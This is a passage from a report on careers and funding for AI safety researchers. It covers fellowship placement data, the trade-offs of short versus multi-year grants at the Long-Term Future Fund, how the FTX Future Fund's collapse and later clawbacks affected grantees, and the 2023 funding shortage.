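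Clay also arrived at about 80 per cent for the nine fellowships together, and found that most of those still in AI safety worked for nonprofits. He produced these numbers quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide whose work counted. When readers were surprised by how high the figure was, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of writing about hiring in the field, cautions that the true share across all late-stage fellowships could well be lower than 80 per cent, especially for short or remote ones, because MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than most programmes do.

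MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis of the results, participation was voluntary and engaged, successful alumni were more likely to reply. The analysis's employment figures also look wrong. They place all 22 respondents from two extension cohorts at frontier AI companies, but MATS's earlier follow-up of one of those cohorts, the spring 2024 extension, found only one such person among 18. The survey asked whether alumni had received funding after MATS, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how many awards someone has had.

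### Why fellows can finish a programme and still not find a job

*Talent Constraints* projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, more than three times as many as Clay found in nine programmes over several years. If 11.1 per cent of them did another fellowship, as in Clay's data, that would be roughly 220 to 280 people from a single year. The review found no reliable estimate of how many people work full time on AI safety in 2026, which makes the number of graduates difficult to compare with the number of jobs.

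Many of these graduates are junior, and few people are available to supervise them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field, and technical organisations described a shortage of senior researchers who could manage others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so an organisation may have the money for another junior post and still leave it unfilled. It instead hires people who need little supervision, usually those with experience. Some larger organisations could not hire because of internal limits on headcount.

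Employers have little supervision to spare for a bad hire, so they look for strong evidence about each candidate. The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague they knew, more than degrees, interviews or even publications. A fellowship can supply this kind of evidence, because the mentor sees the fellow's work every week. But three months is often not enough. Interviewees said they could not always tell whether a fellow could work independently or had done well because a mentor was supervising closely.

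This gives fellows a sensible reason to take another short award. A second fellowship adds a second mentor who can vouch for them, and an extension shows how they work with less help. A year of independent research could show still more if someone employers trust sees enough of it. Employers say they want people who work well alone, but an independent researcher who becomes very good at this may have nobody to confirm it without regular contact with people employers trust.

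If every fellow did a second fellowship, employers would know more about the candidates but would have no more supervisors, so they could still take on only as many people as before. The extra award may get one fellow a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, but it helps the field as a whole to the extent that employers leave posts empty because they cannot tell who is good, or that fellows learn enough to need less supervision. To give employers more evidence, the interviewees suggested standard evaluations written by mentors, and four-week work trials that would let an organisation assess four or five times as many people but would reduce research output.

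AI tools may make the shortage of junior jobs worse. Interviewees expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They said experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they can recognise and correct badly designed code, while junior engineers tend to accept it. But the interviewees expected researchers who can choose promising questions and direct AI systems to become more valuable.

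MATS describes its account as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also trains fellows, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships matter for hiring. *Talent Constraints* reaches similar conclusions, but it draws heavily on MATS material and cites these interviews, so it adds only limited independent support.

About 2,200 people applied for the 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, and 569 of them, about 26 per cent, had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Some people may therefore spend a year or more applying before their first award, and surveys of alumni don't cover that period.

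### How to tell a holding pattern from a short transition

Surveys taken at a single point in time can make long stays look more common than they are. Suppose 100 people start independent research every year. Eighty find a job after six months, and 20 stay on grants for three years. On any given day, the people on grants will include about 40 from the first group (80 × 0.5) and 60 from the second (20 × 3). A survey of current independent researchers would suggest that most stay for years, even though 80% of the people who start leave after six months.

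MATS's 2024 survey avoided this problem by surveying everyone who had finished its programme, but a single survey can't show how long people stay independent. The 29 per cent who were independent could be the same people year after year, or many people passing through for a few months each. MATS could find out by surveying the same alumni again. Suppose that 29 out of 100 alumni were independent in each of two surveys a year apart. If nobody had moved, all 29 would be the same people. If being independent one year had no bearing on the next, only about eight people (29 per cent of 29) would be independent in both surveys.

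The existing surveys don't establish how quickly people move on from independent research. A third of the extension scholars whom MATS followed up were independent after five months, and 29 per cent of the alumni in the 2024 survey were independent between roughly six months and two years after their programme. These shares are similar, but they come from different cohorts, one of them represented by only 18 people, and the extension scholars had already chosen to continue their research.

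The best evidence would come from a study that followed everyone who starts a fellowship in a given year and recorded what they were doing each month, including any time without income. EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, has published a similar analysis, tracing the careers of 2,284 people who finished a PhD or postdoc there between 1997 and 2020. AI safety programmes are much younger, but the first MATS fellows have had nearly five years to move on. Clay's dataset would be a practical place to start because LinkedIn profiles usually show when a job or fellowship began and ended. He has already suggested using the data to see how many alumni remain in the field after one, two and three years.

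With histories like these, researchers could check whether the chance of getting a lasting job rises with each award. If short awards help people move into lasting jobs, those with two awards should be more likely to find one in the following year than those with one award, because they have more finished work and more references. If the awards only keep people waiting, the chance should stay low or fall. The comparison would need to be between people with similar records, because the strongest candidates tend to get jobs first, which lowers the average prospects of those who remain even if no individual's prospects decline.

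Job histories still don't show whether researchers are independent by choice. A researcher who has spent four years on grants and turned down several jobs has chosen independence, while one who has applied for every suitable post for eighteen months without an offer is in a holding pattern. To distinguish them, a survey of independent researchers would need to include questions on whether they had applied for permanent jobs in the past year, had received any offers, and would accept one now.

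## Why do funders commit for months rather than years?

Funders rarely pay for several years at once, because they know little about a new applicant, doubt that many people work well without supervision, and cannot be sure of their own income. Multi-year grants would spare researchers most of their applications.

### Paying to find out who does good work

Adam Gleave explained the first of these reasons in a public question session, announced for early December in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report. He wrote that employers avoid risky hires because firing people damages morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A grant lets someone who might be very good build a portfolio that an employer can judge. The fund was willing to pay for projects that would probably fail, as long as a few might succeed spectacularly, but it did not want to renew a grant that was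 clearly not working.

Gleave said that the bar for renewals tended to be higher than for first grants. Renewal applicants may still succeed more often than newcomers, since the fund has already chosen them once, but they have to show strong progress, and the fund examines their past work in detail. He named Joe Collman and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as people who had met this bar. He expected most grants to individuals not to be renewals, because many paid for a career change or a one-off project.

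The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes invented grants that its managers blended from real applications, and some of them show how the fund weighed an applicant's record. One was $85,000 for a year of theoretical research by a computer scientist whose earlier LTFF grant had produced no substantial results. The fund would make this grant only if it raised about $7.5 million over six months, more than it had spent in any six months before November 2022. It would give a highly recommended newcomer $55,000 for a year of independent research even if it had only $100,000 to give away. The two grants also differ in size and subject, but they suggest that a disappointing first grant could hurt an applicant more than having no record.

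Short first grants can save funders a lot of money. Suppose a year of one person's work costs about $100,000, as the LTFF estimates, and four out of ten new researchers do work worth continuing. Committing to all ten for three years would cost $3.0 million. Funding all ten for one year would cost $1.0 million, and continuing the best four for two more years would cost $0.8 million, for a total of $1.8 million. The funder would get the same twelve years of work from the four good researchers and save $1.2 million, enough to try out twelve more newcomers for a year.

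This calculation assumes that the good researchers wait to hear whether the funder will renew their grants, and that they work normally in the meantime. Some will take a job instead, and others will spend the last months of each grant looking for one. The table shows how much of the saving remains if two of the four leave after the first year, if all of them spend the last three months of every one-year grant job-hunting, or if both happen.

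| Under one-year grants | Spent | Years of good work | Cost of matching the three-year commitments | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four stay and work throughout | $1.8M | 12 | $1.8M | $1.2M |
| Two of the four leave after a year | $1.4M | 8 | $2.1M | $0.9M |
| All four stay but job-hunt | $1.8M | 9 | $2.2M | $0.8M |
| Two leave, and all four job-hunt | $1.4M | 6 | $2.6M | $0.4M |

The fourth column scales up the one-year scheme to produce as much good work as the three-year commitments. Those commitments produce 12 years of good work in the first two rows and 11 in the others, where people on three-year grants would also job-hunt for their last three months.

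Together, the two problems eliminate two-thirds of the saving. The actual loss may be smaller than the table shows, since a researcher who leaves for a safety team at an AI company is counted as lost to the field. It may also be larger, because someone in their third year on a problem probably gets more done than the newcomer who replaces them. The figures also depend on the funder being able to pick the right four people from less than a year of results.

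The argument that short grants help funders learn whom to keep funding is weakest for people who have already done good work. If the funder expected eight of the ten to be worth continuing, one-year grants would cost $2.6 million and save only $0.4 million. If those eight then spent three months of every year job-hunting, getting as much research from them as under the three-year commitments would cost about $3.2 million, which is more than the commitments themselves.

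In *ryancarey's shortform*, Ryan Carey similarly argues for grants of two to five years. Some people have gone years without a rejection and still have to apply every year. Carey thinks they would probably return any money they didn't need, so funders would waste little by committing for longer, and both sides would spend less time on applications. He also suggests that grantmakers may overlook the value of a secure income because most of them have one.

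Others on the same forum have defended annual decisions. One commenter pointed out that a funder who gives an experienced person $300,000 for three years gives up the chance to support a better newcomer in the second and third years. Another compared grants to ordinary jobs in the United States, where employers can usually dismiss someone at any time and nobody gets a three-year guarantee. But unlike a job, a grant ends unless someone renews it, so a busy funder who does nothing leaves the researcher without an income.

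### Doubts about research without supervision

A funder who trusts an applicant's ability may still doubt that they will do well working alone. Gleave had a fairly high bar for long-term independent research. He said in the December 2020 session that he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant. He was happy for the LTFF to support people who were not quite ready for a job but probably would be within a few years. He did not want a large share of the field to work independently for long, because he saw huge advantages in the structure and mentoring an organisation provides.

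According to Gleave, some of his colleagues worried more than he did about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people outside them. A commenter objected that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one revealed little about an applicant's ability. Asya Bergal, who also managed the fund, agreed, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. The commenter also noted that the founders of existing safety organisations had not had mentors in AI safety themselves.

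The argument continued in June 2021, in the discussion of *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*. A critic thought the LTFF's managers were too sceptical of independent researchers, and cited an outside analysis of a small sample of LTFF grants in which independent researchers had done better than organisations. One of the managers replied that hardly any other funder had supported as many independent researchers. The manager expected many great things from independent research, but thought it was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who could waste their talent and have a bad time. Someone else at EA Funds believed the highest-rated grant in the LTFF's history had gone to independent research.

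The critic replied that applicants know their own psychology and prospects better than a busy grantmaker does, and that a PhD can also waste talent, and for five to ten times as long. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, but did not think the risk grew in proportion to the length of the program, because many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them.

In the months after FTX collapsed, a researcher who had worked on alignment at the nonprofit FAR AI for eighteen months described independent research as the default for people who wanted to stay in the field but could not get a full-time position. The researcher doubted that most people could make much progress without supervision, and knew of no other field where juniors worked alone like this. They also thought the career risk was worse than in a PhD, because even a mediocre PhD ends with a degree, while two years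 of independent work with little to show for it looks bad on a CV. An independent researcher in London agreed that slow feedback made it hard to know whether to persist with an idea or drop it. Another commenter, more optimistic, guessed that the best junior researchers could lead teams after a year or two of working on their own.

These comments are personal impressions, but they give funders good reason to worry about isolation. They give little reason to prefer short grants, because a researcher on a six-month grant has no more supervision than one on a three-year grant. A shorter grant does limit how long someone can remain stuck, provided that somebody competent reads the work at renewal. But if researchers are independent only because there are too few jobs, refusing to renew their grants does not create more jobs. Funders could address isolation more directly by paying for mentors,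 or by helping organisations hire more people, which Gleave said he preferred.

Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager, and Caleb Parikh warned donors that small grants support a community of grantseekers who might do more good in technology, policy or academia. They regarded this as a structural drawback of funding individuals and did not expect to solve it. Both points appear in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), an appeal for money for the LTFF and its sister fund for community projects.

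### The fund's own income

A fund that relies on donations may not know how much it can spend next year. In its May 2021 report, EA Funds expected the LTFF to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. Part of that money depended on the LTFF's pending request to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million.

The LTFF's forecasts were still uncertain in 2023, when Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the fund with a temporary offer to add $2 for every $1 from other donors. The fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months but, based on past trends, expected about $2.1 million, including Open Philanthropy's share. Two weeks after Linch and calebp published the fund's appeal, it could already count on about $3.3 million. A manager who had promised several years of stipends based on any of these figures could have been badly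 wrong.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) could have evened out its income by saving in good years, but by default it did so only over months. The fund explained that its managers did not claim to know how the need for money would change over the years, and thought donors should decide when to give. It added that they could not invest idle money as aggressively as a large foundation or a wealthy individual could, and that donors had complained in the past when funds were slow to give money away.

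These are reasons not to promise money the fund doesn't have, but it can still make longer grants with money already in the bank. With $3 million in hand, a fund can pay thirty people for one year or ten people for three years without committing any future donations. If donations then stop, all thirty are looking for work after a year, while the ten still have two years left. One-year grants support more people at first, but leave each of them to bear the risk that donors will give less. Someone with rent to pay is usually less able to bear that risk than a fund with many donors.

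### The 2023 proposal to pay three months at a time

In August 2023 the LTFF was short of money and had raised its funding bar, and a donor suggested making its grants even shorter. On 30 August, under the appeal by Linch and calebp, Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later, though he called the figure mostly a gut impression. His reasons were that the fund had unusually many good applications and unusually little money, and that he expected donations to pick up towards December.

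The donor, who posted as TylerMaule, found this implausible. He had noticed that many of the LTFF's sample grants were stipends for six to twelve months. The next day he asked why the fund could not pay half of each grant immediately and hold another round in three months, once the large donors had contributed.

In the discussion under Linch's and Parikh's appeal, a fund manager gave four general drawbacks of short funding, written by GPT-4, such as more paperwork and a bias towards quick results, and then added more specific ones. The manager called being an independent researcher on a twelve-month grant "already quite rough" and expected a three-month system to drive some people into academia or industry. Most grantees had good alternatives, especially financially, so many would spend much of a three-month grant looking for other work. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone for so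 short a time, and the manager was not sure the fund could pay a graduate student for a fraction of a semester.

The donor accepted that paying in full was better for any given researcher, but still preferred to support fourteen people in instalments rather than ten of similar quality up front. The ratio came from Parikh's guess that a dollar was worth 40 per cent more to the fund straight away than in three months. If that was right, the donor thought, spending scarce money on the later months of a grant was wasteful. The manager doubted the guess, and pointed out that the fund could not plan around money a donor was privately thinking of giving later. It would help if donors told the fund their plans, because the fund could then borrow against a firm promise.

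Both were predicting how people would behave, and neither had data on what happened to researchers on three-month grants. The donor's plan also depended on further donations. With $1 million, the fund could give ten people $100,000 each for a year, or twenty people $50,000 each for six months. If enough money came in during those six months, all twenty could continue. If it didn't, the fund would have twenty people with half-finished projects instead of ten with a full year to complete theirs.

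### What this means for six-month grants

The manager objected to three-month grants, but half of a twelve-month grant is six months, a length the LTFF often funded. How far those objections apply to six-month grants depends mainly on how much of each grant period the researcher spends waiting and job-hunting.

The earlier illustration gives a rough answer. Suppose again that four of ten newcomers are worth continuing, and that the funder stops paying the other six when their first grant ends. The table shows the cost per year of research by the four good researchers if they lose one or three months of every grant.

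| Length of each grant | Total cost over three years | Cost per year of good work, one month lost | Cost per year of good work, three months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $1.35M | $169,000 | No research gets done |
| Six months | $1.5M | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Twelve months | $1.8M | $164,000 | $200,000 |
| Three years | $3.0M | $257,000 | $273,000 |

Six-month grants are cheapest when researchers lose only one month of each grant, and twelve-month grants are cheapest when they lose three. The two cost the same when researchers lose about seven weeks. The LTFF's median reply time was well under that, but the wait at Lightcone Commons can be much longer. A funder that wants to make six-month grants therefore needs to reply quickly and reliably, or researchers will sensibly start looking for other work well before the money runs out.

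The table is biased towards short grants in one respect, because it is based on the assumption that a funder learns as much from six months of work as from twelve. When researchers apply for renewal, they have only a few months of results to show. That may be enough for the funder to tell if someone has done nothing, but many good projects look unpromising at that stage, so the funder will sometimes drop researchers whose work deserved more support.

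Six months can still be the right length for work with a natural end, such as finishing a paper begun during a fellowship, or for a first test of someone the funder barely knows. But by the time a researcher asks for a fourth six-month grant, the funder has more than a year of work to judge and would learn little from another short trial.

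## What happened to grantees when the FTX Future Fund collapsed?

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. AI safety was among its main interests, along with pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term prospects. When the fund opened in late February 2022, its team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion, according to *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). The LTFF gave away about $10 million that year. The FTX Future Fund stopped work less than nine months after opening. Some grantees lost money they had planned to live on, and others feared having to repay money they had already spent.

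### How people got money in 2022

The FTX Future Fund's first open call ran for three weeks, until 21 March. More than 1,700 applied and the fund accepted 69 of them, about 4 per cent. It also had more than 100 regrantors, people who recommended grants from budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Staff checked these recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically decided within 72 hours. By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants, 60 of them for work on AI. They made 110 of the fund's 119 grants of less than $50,000. The fund did not publish a list of regrantors, so a researcher without contacts could not easily approach one.

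Some people found other funders generous too. A researcher in Oxford, newly funded by the LTFF, described requesting £40,000 to spend six months on alignment and receiving the full amount. It matched the researcher's salary at a previous start-up job, plus a small budget for expenses. The researcher heard about the grant at an all-expenses-paid retreat near San Francisco, where people were listing on a whiteboard how they would spend practically unlimited money. The grant arrived in a single payment as large as the researcher's life savings, and the researcher felt angry that years of thrift had become irrelevant. The researcher also struggled to write, and noted that the only consequence of producing nothing would be losing future funding.

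This is one person's experience, and a commenter pointed out that ignoring the budget is a common brainstorming exercise. But the account helps explain why someone might have left a job that year without much in savings, since money seemed easy to replace.

### How much the fund promised and how much it paid

By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to archived copies of its website cited in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, Reuters, 2023). AI accounted for 76 of these, worth about $20 million. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (ChainCatcher, 2022) counted another $50 million promised by regrantors.

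The Future Fund's team resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The five people who signed the resignation statement could no longer process grants and had fundamental doubts about the legitimacy of the business that funded the grants. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*).

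The $160 million is what the fund had awarded by September, not what it left unpaid. The best figure for unpaid grants is about $90 million, from an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. If that person and ChainCatcher are both right, the fund had paid out about $120 million. The amount paid may be lower. In October the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, said it had given $90 million through the Future Fund, and it was unclear how much of this had reached recipients, according to Deccan Herald's *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, a syndicated New York Times story.

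FTX's support for AI safety can look much larger than it was because FTX also invested in the AI company Anthropic. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, of which Anthropic received $500 million. The $500 million bought a stake in the company and was never available for researchers' living costs. The Times put the Future Fund's own commitment to AI safety at $30 million, in line with the $20 million the fund had reported in June.

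Even grants the fund had formally approved depended on FTX continuing to make money. Asked in October whether he had set up an endowment, Bankman-Fried told the Times that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he did not have enough ready cash. A three-year grant from such a fund could offer less security than a one-year grant paid in full at the start, and grantees had no easy way to tell. Two organisations, Our World in Data and the research nonprofit MITRE, turned down grants from the fund after looking into them, but neither would tell Bloomberg why. A lawyer interviewed for the same story thought academics and nonprofits could not have been expected to find a fraud large professional investors had missed.

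### Promised money that never came

Korbinian Kettnaker started a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. He had a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund to cover tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. He expected the money before his first end-of-term bill, but the fund had not paid when FTX collapsed in November. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left on 1 February, Howcroft reported.

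Kettnaker had a university place he might return to. An independent researcher in the same position has no such place and no institution to negotiate with, and may already have given up a salary. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who also had an FTX grant, writes in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that she knew someone who had left her job and moved to another country expecting the FTX money to continue. That person then had to pay to move home and start again. Elizabeth thought the decision would have been unwise even without the fraud.

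Grantees with a binding agreement could file a claim for the unpaid money in the bankruptcy, but only as unsecured creditors, meaning that no particular asset was set aside to pay them. In November 2022 nobody knew if anything would be left for creditors who had not been customers of the exchange, so grantees could not rely on a claim to pay December's rent.

### How clawbacks worked

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets form an estate, which lawyers manage on behalf of the creditors. The estate can recover some payments the company made before the bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posted under her first name, explained the two main ways of doing this in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (Molly, 2022).

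A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about 11 August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying some creditors ahead of others. A fraudulent conveyance claim can cover payments made up to two years before the filing. Lawyers bring fraudulent conveyance claims less often because these are harder to prove, and tend to pursue large or irregular payments. Even if the recipient did nothing wrong, the estate can argue that the company meant to keep money from its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got too little in return for the payment.

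| Grantee's position on 11 November 2022 | Legal risk or remedy |
|---|---|
| Paid between February and early August | Possible fraudulent conveyance claim |
| Paid from about 11 August onwards | Possible preference claim or fraudulent conveyance claim |
| Promised money but not paid | Could file a claim as an unsecured creditor if the agreement was binding |

Some grantees were in two of these positions. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, had received $25,000 in May and $350,000 in August. It had already spent the first grant and decided not to spend the second until the situation was clearer. The May payment had come from North Dimension, one of the bankrupt companies, so the estate could trace it directly.

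Lawyers disagreed about the risk to grantees. Molly expected that the estate would probably ask people paid in the last 90 days to return some or all of the money. A commenter who had spoken to other lawyers got the impression that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another commenter pointed out both could be right, since a letter demanding repayment costs little to send and the estate might ask for money it would not win in court.

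Even a small clawback risk was hard for an individual to manage, and it could cause a funding gap before anyone had asked for repayment. Suppose a researcher had received $50,000 in September for six months of work and had $40,000 left in November. Spending it could leave them owing the estate money they no longer had, while setting it aside in case of a claim would leave them with no income for the remaining months.

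Returning the money was also complicated. In late 2022 FTX announced a process for returning it voluntarily, and Open Philanthropy's lawyers warned grantees to get a signed release so that the estate could not make another claim. On 5 February 2023 FTX asked recipients of payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and threatened legal action if they did not. The announcement did not name the Future Fund. By April, Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen people in Europe and the United States who had received between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund. None had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

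### How the claims ended

The estate went after the largest donations first. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner's findings, published in May 2024, that FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing, an average of up to $1.4 million each, and had concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than they could recover. Molly still knew of many people who had received less than $50,000 and got clawback letters.

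Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed EA Funds at the time, also reached a settlement with the estate. A commenter on *habryka's Quick takes* wrote that, according to the court papers, it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of money that Effective Ventures had passed on. Another commenter put FTX's funding of the group at roughly $22 million.

The deadline for clawback suits under American bankruptcy law passed in November 2024, and the estate does not appear to have extended it. Molly wrote in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that grantees should therefore be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend it. A grantee in New Zealand thought local law might allow claims for six years, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would pursue a small grant.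 Another commenter was surprised that the recipient's country would matter.

Elizabeth faced the threat for two years, but nothing came of it. She had received $33,000 in the summer of 2022, outside the 90-day period, and had spent about four-fifths of it by November. She waited for the estate to contact her but got only one email, which she ignored because it looked like a scam. After the deadline passed, she decided she did not want to keep the unspent money, because it had been stolen from FTX's customers. She emailed the estate for months offering to return it but got no reply, and planned to give it to Feeding America, a food charity, instead.

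Elizabeth found it easy to stop her FTX project because she worked for many clients and kept savings for periods without work. She did not think people should ruin their lives to return the money. Someone who lived on a single grant had much less choice.

### Emergency funding

Open Philanthropy invited people affected by the collapse to apply for new funding if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. This included people whose grants had not arrived and people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short, and one applicant reported being told to attach the old FTX application instead of writing anything new. Open Philanthropy promised to prioritise urgent cases that were clearly good enough, and to try to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks.

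Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the lost grants. It planned to judge applications by its usual standard, which it expected to raise because there was less money in the field, though it would give some weight to stability. It also didn't expect to insure grantees against clawbacks. A commenter explained that such insurance could backfire, because if the estate knew that a wealthy funder would cover the cost, it would have more reason to sue a recipient who could not pay and less reason to settle for less.

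Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 in grants for the career transitions of individuals who had lost Future Fund money. At $100,000 a year, that would support 15 people for six months each. The total is less than 1 per cent of the $90 million that reportedly went unpaid, but it excludes grants to organisations, which are recorded elsewhere. The grants paid for people to find their next position rather than to finish the projects that FTX had funded.

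Smaller offers came more quickly. Nonlinear, an organisation in the effective altruism community, offered bridge funding to Future Fund grantees for whom less than $10,000 would make a substantial difference. The application form took under ten minutes. For a researcher living on $100,000 a year, $10,000 would last about five weeks. A separate round of AI safety microgrants offered up to $2,000 per person from a total of $6,000. These amounts could pay the rent while someone looked for work or waited for a larger funder, but they could not replace a year's grant.

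### The shortage reaches the LTFF

The collapse soon affected applicants to the LTFF, which was not part of FTX despite the similar name. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because there was less money for work on the long-term future. According to Bergal and colleagues, the new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. By mid-2023 the fund had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of grants above the new bar.

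Together, these two changes could have affected more than half of the people the LTFF would previously have funded. Out of 100 grants that it would have made in early 2022, about 72 would have met the new bar. If 40 per cent of those were put on hold, about 43 would have been paid without delay. The real number may have been different because the mix of applications had changed. The fund expected to make several of the delayed grants after raising more money.

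The LTFF had $992,871 in reserve on 3 July 2023. It had been spending about $1 million a month that spring, so the reserve would last about a month without new donations. Oliver Habryka was very uncertain whether to cut stipends substantially, even if that meant losing talented people, so that the field could cope better with a sudden loss of funding.

Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022, switched to its two-for-one matching offer in August, capped at $3.5 million over six months. Caleb Parikh, posting as calebp, explained that both organisations had become keener for the LTFF to be visibly independent since the Future Fund closed. But in the short term, the change made the LTFF depend on small donors just as they were giving less, which Parikh blamed partly on the falling value of cryptocurrencies and technology shares.

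In July, John Wentworth, who was living on an LTFF grant, described the change in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023). For years, grantmakers had told him that they had more money than good projects, but within a month or two this had reversed. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new funding round, had received far more promising applications than it could fund. He suggested that applicants might do better by asking for less, and thought that grants to train newcomers made much less sense for the time being. His account relied on casual conversations with grantmakers, but the LTFF's accounts support it in the fund's own case.

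His description fits small grants better than the whole field. A commenter had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they lacked people to evaluate AI safety grants, not money. Another objected that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants, as a funder short of money would. A third calculated that Open Philanthropy had made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF had made 135, averaging $38,000. Large and small grants may take similar effort to evaluate, so a large funder short of staff has good reason to fund organisations rather than individuals. The LTFF could turn an individual away for lack of money while a funder with much more money lacked the staff to consider the application.

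### Lost money or more applicants?

The LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Grantees looking to replace lost FTX money cannot account for most of this growth, because the monthly average nearly doubled in 2022, and FTX was solvent for most of that year.

The fund's forecast from August 2023 gives a rough way to separate the two causes. Parikh expected about $120,000 a month from the public, which Open Philanthropy would increase to $360,000. The fund wanted to spend about $1 million a month, which left a gap of about $640,000. The table shows how large the gap would have been with the same income but fewer applicants, assuming that the amount the fund wanted to spend rises in proportion to the number of applications.

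| Applications a month | Money needed a month | Gap with $360,000 of income | Part of the $640,000 gap due to extra applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, as in early 2023 | $1,000,000 | $640,000 | n/a |
| 69, as in 2022 | $767,000 | $407,000 | $233,000 (36%) |
| 35, as in late 2021 | $389,000 | $29,000 | $611,000 (95%) |

Compared with 2022, lost income was the larger cause, explaining about two-thirds of the gap in this calculation. Changing income while keeping applications the same gives a similar result. The LTFF gave away about $830,000 a month in 2022, and the same income in 2023 would have reduced the gap to $170,000. Compared with late 2021, though, almost the whole gap comes from the growth in applications, since the LTFF's expected income in 2023 would nearly have covered the smaller field of two years earlier.

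This calculation assumes that new applicants were as likely as earlier ones to deserve funding and asked for as much money. If many of the extra applications were weak, the number of applicants mattered less than the table suggests. The LTFF's reported funding gap covered only projects it wanted to fund, so more hopeless applications would have given its managers more work without increasing the gap.

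The two causes are also connected. A commenter under Wentworth's post argued that FTX's money, and the prospect of more, had encouraged people to enter the field and start projects. When the fund closed, those people needed support from funders that had not planned for them. Others came for different reasons. Wentworth noted that alignment research had gone mainstream, and another commenter was surprised by how many skilled people at a London conference were moving into interpretability from other fields.

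The LTFF's shortage had eased somewhat by 21 December 2023, when it had received enough donations to use all of Open Philanthropy's matching money. Open Philanthropy gave $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million, which implies that the fund took in at least $5.25 million in about four months, including the match. It had wanted roughly $6 million for six months. The improvement came too late for some researchers, such as anyone whose six-month grant began in January 2023 and who had to seek a renewal while the fund was running out of money. A twelve-month grant from the same date would have let them wait until the autumn, when donations were recovering.

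## Do short grants and funding gaps interrupt or narrow research?

Critics of short awards say that funding gaps drive people out of research, that an early renewal date pushes researchers towards low-risk projects they can finish quickly, and that applying for grants takes time away from research. These are separate claims, and nobody appears to have tested them in a controlled study of AI safety grantees. The best evidence comes from American universities, where grants last for years and most researchers also have an employer.

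### Do people leave when the money stops?

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies people who worked in university laboratories funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research. Some labs had their R01, the standard NIH research grant, renewed on time, while others waited more than 30 days. The study links university payment records to tax and earnings records to show who was still working in the United States afterwards. It then compares the change in the labs that had to wait with the change in the labs that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups.

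In labs with only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance that someone was not working in the US by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 per cent. About half of the additional people not working in the US seem to have left the country for good. They were 90 per cent less likely to publish, so few of them can have continued their research in a lab abroad.

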